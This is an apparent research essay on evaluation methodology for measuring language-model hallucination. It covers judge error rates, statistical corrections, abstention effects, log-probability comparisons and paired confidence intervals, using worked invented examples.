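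They do not expect their score to catch falsehoods that a model states with high confidence. When Gemma 2 9B gave BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 a probability of 0.761, its confidence by this formula would have been at least 0.64, no matter how the remaining probability was spread. Sampling wouldn't reliably reveal the error either, because most samples would repeat it. Both methods detect a model's uncertainty about what to write, and a model that has learned a misconception may have very little uncertainty.

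*Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the severity of hallucinations with a measure of uncertainty. One language model repeatedly rewrote questions about a source text to make another hallucinate, and a judge rated the severity of each hallucination from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues also sampled ten replies to each of 2,200 prompts, measured how much the replies varied in meaning, and subtracted how much uncertainty they expressed in words. A model that gives a different answer each time without expressing any doubt would score high on this measure.

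The correlation between severity and this uncertainty gap was only 0.07 for claims that the source did not support and 0.14 for errors in interpretation or reasoning. The gap therefore accounted for at most 2% of the variation in severity. Lee and colleagues explain that a model can give the same unsupported answer every time, so that its answers vary little, or express doubt while hallucinating, which lowers the gap.

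The judge's ratings are an imperfect standard for this comparison. An expert who re-rated 50 of the replies was within 10 points of the judge on 45 of them, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.68. The search also kept the replies that the judge rated most severe, which makes it more likely that some high ratings were mistakes. The judge gave about 756 of the 1,000 replies kept in the main experiment a rating of at least 80, but a model-assisted check found unsupported claims in 577. Some of this difference may be legitimate, because a reply can contain a reasoning error without adding an unsupported claim.

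## How the design of an evaluation can reverse its result

Suppose researchers alter a model and have it answer the same 1,000 short questions before and after the change. For each question, they also check whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than a false one. The numbers are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 400 | 350 |
| Wrong replies | 500 | 250 |
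| Abstentions | 100 | 400 |
| Correct rate | 40% | 35% |
| Hallucination rate over all questions | 50% | 25% |
| Hallucination rate over attempted questions | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Pairwise accuracy | 70% | 70% |

The intervention made the model worse as measured by the correct rate and better as measured by either hallucination rate, while pairwise accuracy did not change. This can happen if the model mainly learned to answer "I don't know" more often, since abstention can leave the log-probability gap unchanged.

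A model can abstain more often without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know. If the model had abstained on a random 300 of the 900 questions it used to answer, it would have lost about 133 correct replies and 167 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate over all questions would still have fallen, to 33%, but its rate over attempted questions would have stayed at 55.6%. In the example, the rate over attempted questions fell to 41.7% because 250 of the 300 lost replies were wrong.

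Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the penalty for an error. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. The altered model then earns 50 fewer points for correct answers but avoids 250 penalties of k points each, so it scores higher whenever k is above 0.2. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets k to zero and favours the original model.

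### When the judge's errors change

A judge can also reverse a result if the intervention changes how often it makes mistakes. Two numbers describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of false replies that the judge flags as false, and specificity is the share of all other replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. The rate that the judge reports is then

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

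Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to LLM judges. They use it to estimate the share of correct replies, but it also works for the share of false ones.

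In a second invented example, an intervention reduces the true hallucination rate from 20% to 15% but also makes replies longer. The longer replies contain more details that the judge can wrongly object to, so its specificity falls:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 20% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Observed hallucination rate | 22% | 23.7% |
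| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 20% | 15% |
| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 20% | 22% |

False alarms make up 4% of all replies before the intervention and 10.2% after it. The judge's raw verdicts would therefore show a slight increase in hallucination, although the intervention had removed a quarter of it.

Correcting the new version's result with the judge's error rates on the old version makes the error larger. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) explains why by splitting the error in an observed difference into two parts. In this example, the hallucination rate appears to rise by 1.7 percentage points when it actually falls by 5, an error of 6.7 points. The judge's lower specificity on the new version accounts for 5.95 points, and the other 0.75 arises because an imperfect judge shrinks any difference between two versions. The correction removes the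 0.75 but divides the 5.95 by 0.85, the old value of sensitivity + specificity − 1. The error grows to 7 points, so the hallucination rate appears to rise by 2 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of two judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma was 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma (sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen (0.38 and 0.53). Judges this poor are an extreme case, and two versions of one model probably resemble each other more than Gemma resembles Qwen, but an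 evaluator can't know that a judge has the same error rates on both versions without checking.

Longer replies don't always make a judge less accurate. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judges on six datasets. Their accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets, including one that tested whether they could tell if an answer was correct. On another, some judges did better with longer texts. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) checked its judge on 500 facts and found that it was right 92% of the time for short answers and 94% for long ones.

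High accuracy alone doesn't rule out a reversal either, because it doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge 600 answers to very difficult questions, with the correct answers supplied. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. That figure may be too high, because for most answers the researchers treated a verdict as correct when at least 90% of these same judges agreed on it.

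Judge models differed by up to 56.1 percentage points in the share of their mistakes that came from accepting a wrong answer, and detailed prompts lowered this share by 28.9 points. If a judge's accuracy stayed at 96.5%, a 56.1-point shift in this share would change the observed hallucination rate by 3.9 points, nearly as much as the true improvement in the example. Researchers should therefore use the same judge model and prompt throughout a study and report both.

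### Choosing and scoring the answer pairs

A study that uses both measures needs false answers that the model might give. Gekhman and colleagues point out that random ones are usually too easy to rule out. For example, a question about someone's spouse has billions of possible wrong answers, and a model can rank the right name above almost any of them. They therefore took the false answers from the model's own samples. The true answer has to come from the dataset, because the exact reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of their questions.

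Taking false answers only from the original model makes the intervention look better than it is. Suppose the original model's most common wrong answer falls from a probability of 0.50 to 0.10, while another wrong answer rises from 0.10 to 0.50. The model is no more truthful than before, but if the true answer's probability stays the same, its log-probability gap over the first wrong answer grows by 1.6, while its gap over the second shrinks by the same amount. Researchers can avoid this bias by collecting common wrong answers from both versions of the model, pairing each with the true answer, and scoring every pair on both versions.

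Studies should also score the same strings at the same position each time. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, does this by adding "Final answer:" before every pair of candidates. This score is only a relative preference between the two answers, so the study should also report the pair mass (the total probability the model assigns to the two answers) before and after the intervention.

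Another check is to count how often the free-form replies match either candidate. In the first example, suppose the chosen false answers account for 200 of the 500 wrong replies before the change and 100 of the 250 after it. Together with the correct replies, they make up 60% of all replies before the change and 45% after it, so the pairwise measure doesn't cover more than half of the altered model's replies.

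Unlike pair mass, this count includes correct answers that are worded differently, such as a full sentence about Darwin. If the count is high and the pair mass is low, the evaluator has probably scored the wrong wording or position. If both are low, the model mostly abstains or gives other answers.

### Sampling the replies

Sampling several answers to each question makes the measured rate more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the benefit for a test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Grading two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and grading four reduces it by half. Unlimited sampling can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

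Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise, because this can change the score. Suppose a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across questions. Its expected score is 67% at a temperature of 1 but 75% at zero, where it always gives the more probable answer. A study should use the temperature the model will have in practice.

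If the answer is a single token and the model doesn't reason first, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token, p(true), as the score, because this removes the sampling noise. The log-probability gap can't replace p(true).

When a model gives several replies per question, the hallucination rate should be the average over all of them. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, calculate the probability that at least one of N independent replies is correct as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that any one reply is correct. With p = 0.2 and ten replies, the result is 89%, but a user who receives one of the ten at random still gets a wrong answer 80% of the time.

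### Labelling some replies by hand

To measure the judge's mistakes, people have to grade a random sample of replies from before and after the intervention, preferably without knowing which version a reply came from or what the judge decided. The sample must include replies that the judge accepted. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations where people confirmed 23 defects. The judge's observed defect rate was zero, so the correction formula could not recover any of them.

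Prediction-powered inference gives a more precise estimate from the same hand labels. The evaluator calculates how far the judge's rate exceeds the human rate on the labelled replies, then subtracts this difference from the judge's rate on the unlabelled replies. After the intervention in the second example, the difference would be 8.7 points on average, and 23.7% − 8.7% gives 15%. A tuned version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

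Their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues show how many labels the second example would need. Suppose people grade 200 replies from each version and the judge alone grades another 1,000. Treating the two versions as separate samples, the 95% margins of error for the five-point improvement are:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±8.2 points |
| Human grades alone, without the judge | ±7.4 points |
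| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.8 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±5.4 points |

None of these margins is small enough to show reliably that hallucination fell. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. On an easier benchmark, however, a judge did well enough. Fiedler recommends weakening the claim when the judge performs poorly, rather than choosing the method with the most favourable estimate.

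The Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased when the labelled replies come from an older study with a different share of false replies, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased in this situation. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested such shifts and found that the average bias of the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while that of the paper's own calibration method reached 14 points.

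Reusing old labels still requires assuming that the judge's error rates carry over, which failed in the biology comparison. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied a correction based on 164 labelled pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs, including comparisons between human reviewers, which were absent from the labelled set. It calls this assumption "plausible but untested". Labelling a fresh sample from each version removes the need for it.

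### Paired confidence intervals

Both versions answer the same questions, so the analysis should compare them question by question, as Miller recommends. For a yes-or-no outcome with one reply per question, let g be the share of questions that the model gains and l the share that it loses. With n questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √((g + l − (g − l)²) / n)

In the first example, the correct rate falls by 5 points. If the model lost 50 correct answers and gained none, the margin of error is ±1.4 points. If it lost 150 and gained 100, the margin is ±3.1 points. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated would give ±4.2 points in both cases.

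Pairwise accuracy also needs a confidence interval. It could stay at 70% because the gap kept its sign on every question, or because the gap turned positive on 100 questions and negative on 100 others. In the second case, the margin of error on the change is ±2.8 points, so the study could not rule out a small change in either direction.

Pairing is especially useful together with repeated sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that randomness in their answers usually added more noise to the difference between their scores than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions, models that solve about half of them have to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one reply per question. With pairing and averaging over many replies, 2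 to 4 points are enough.

Ten replies to each of 1,000 questions are not 10,000 independent observations, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, uses a bootstrap that repeatedly draws questions at random, keeps all the replies to each, and recalculates the result each time. For judge-corrected rates, Fiedler also redraws the hand-labelled replies so that the interval includes the uncertainty about the judge. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to more than two versions, as when a researcher tests several steering strengths.

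### Which claims each measure supports

By itself, the log-probability gap supports claims about the odds between two answers. A researcher can use it to report that removing a component halved the odds of "Darwin" over "Wallace", or that one steering vector shifts those odds more than another. These claims don't need a judge, and they can be worth making even if no reply changes. The gap can support a claim about how often a model chooses the true answer only when the pair mass is close to one at the point where the model answers.

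In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue that multiple-choice tests are poorly suited to measuring generation, matching how people use models and fully testing knowledge. They prefer tests in which models construct and explain their answers, though they would keep multiple choice for some purposes. Tests that compare the log-probabilities of two candidate answers share the first two limitations.

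Judged free-form replies can support a claim about hallucination without any log-probabilities if the study checks the judge by hand for each version and reports the number of abstentions. The claim applies to the questions, prompt and decoding settings the study used. In the first example, the researchers could say that the model gave half as many false answers, but not that it had learned any new facts.

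We could claim that the model recalls facts better only if its free-form replies had a higher rate of correct answers without more guessing. If the model attempted the same questions as before and got more of them right, a wider log-probability gap on those questions would suggest that the true answers had become more probable relative to the model's usual errors.
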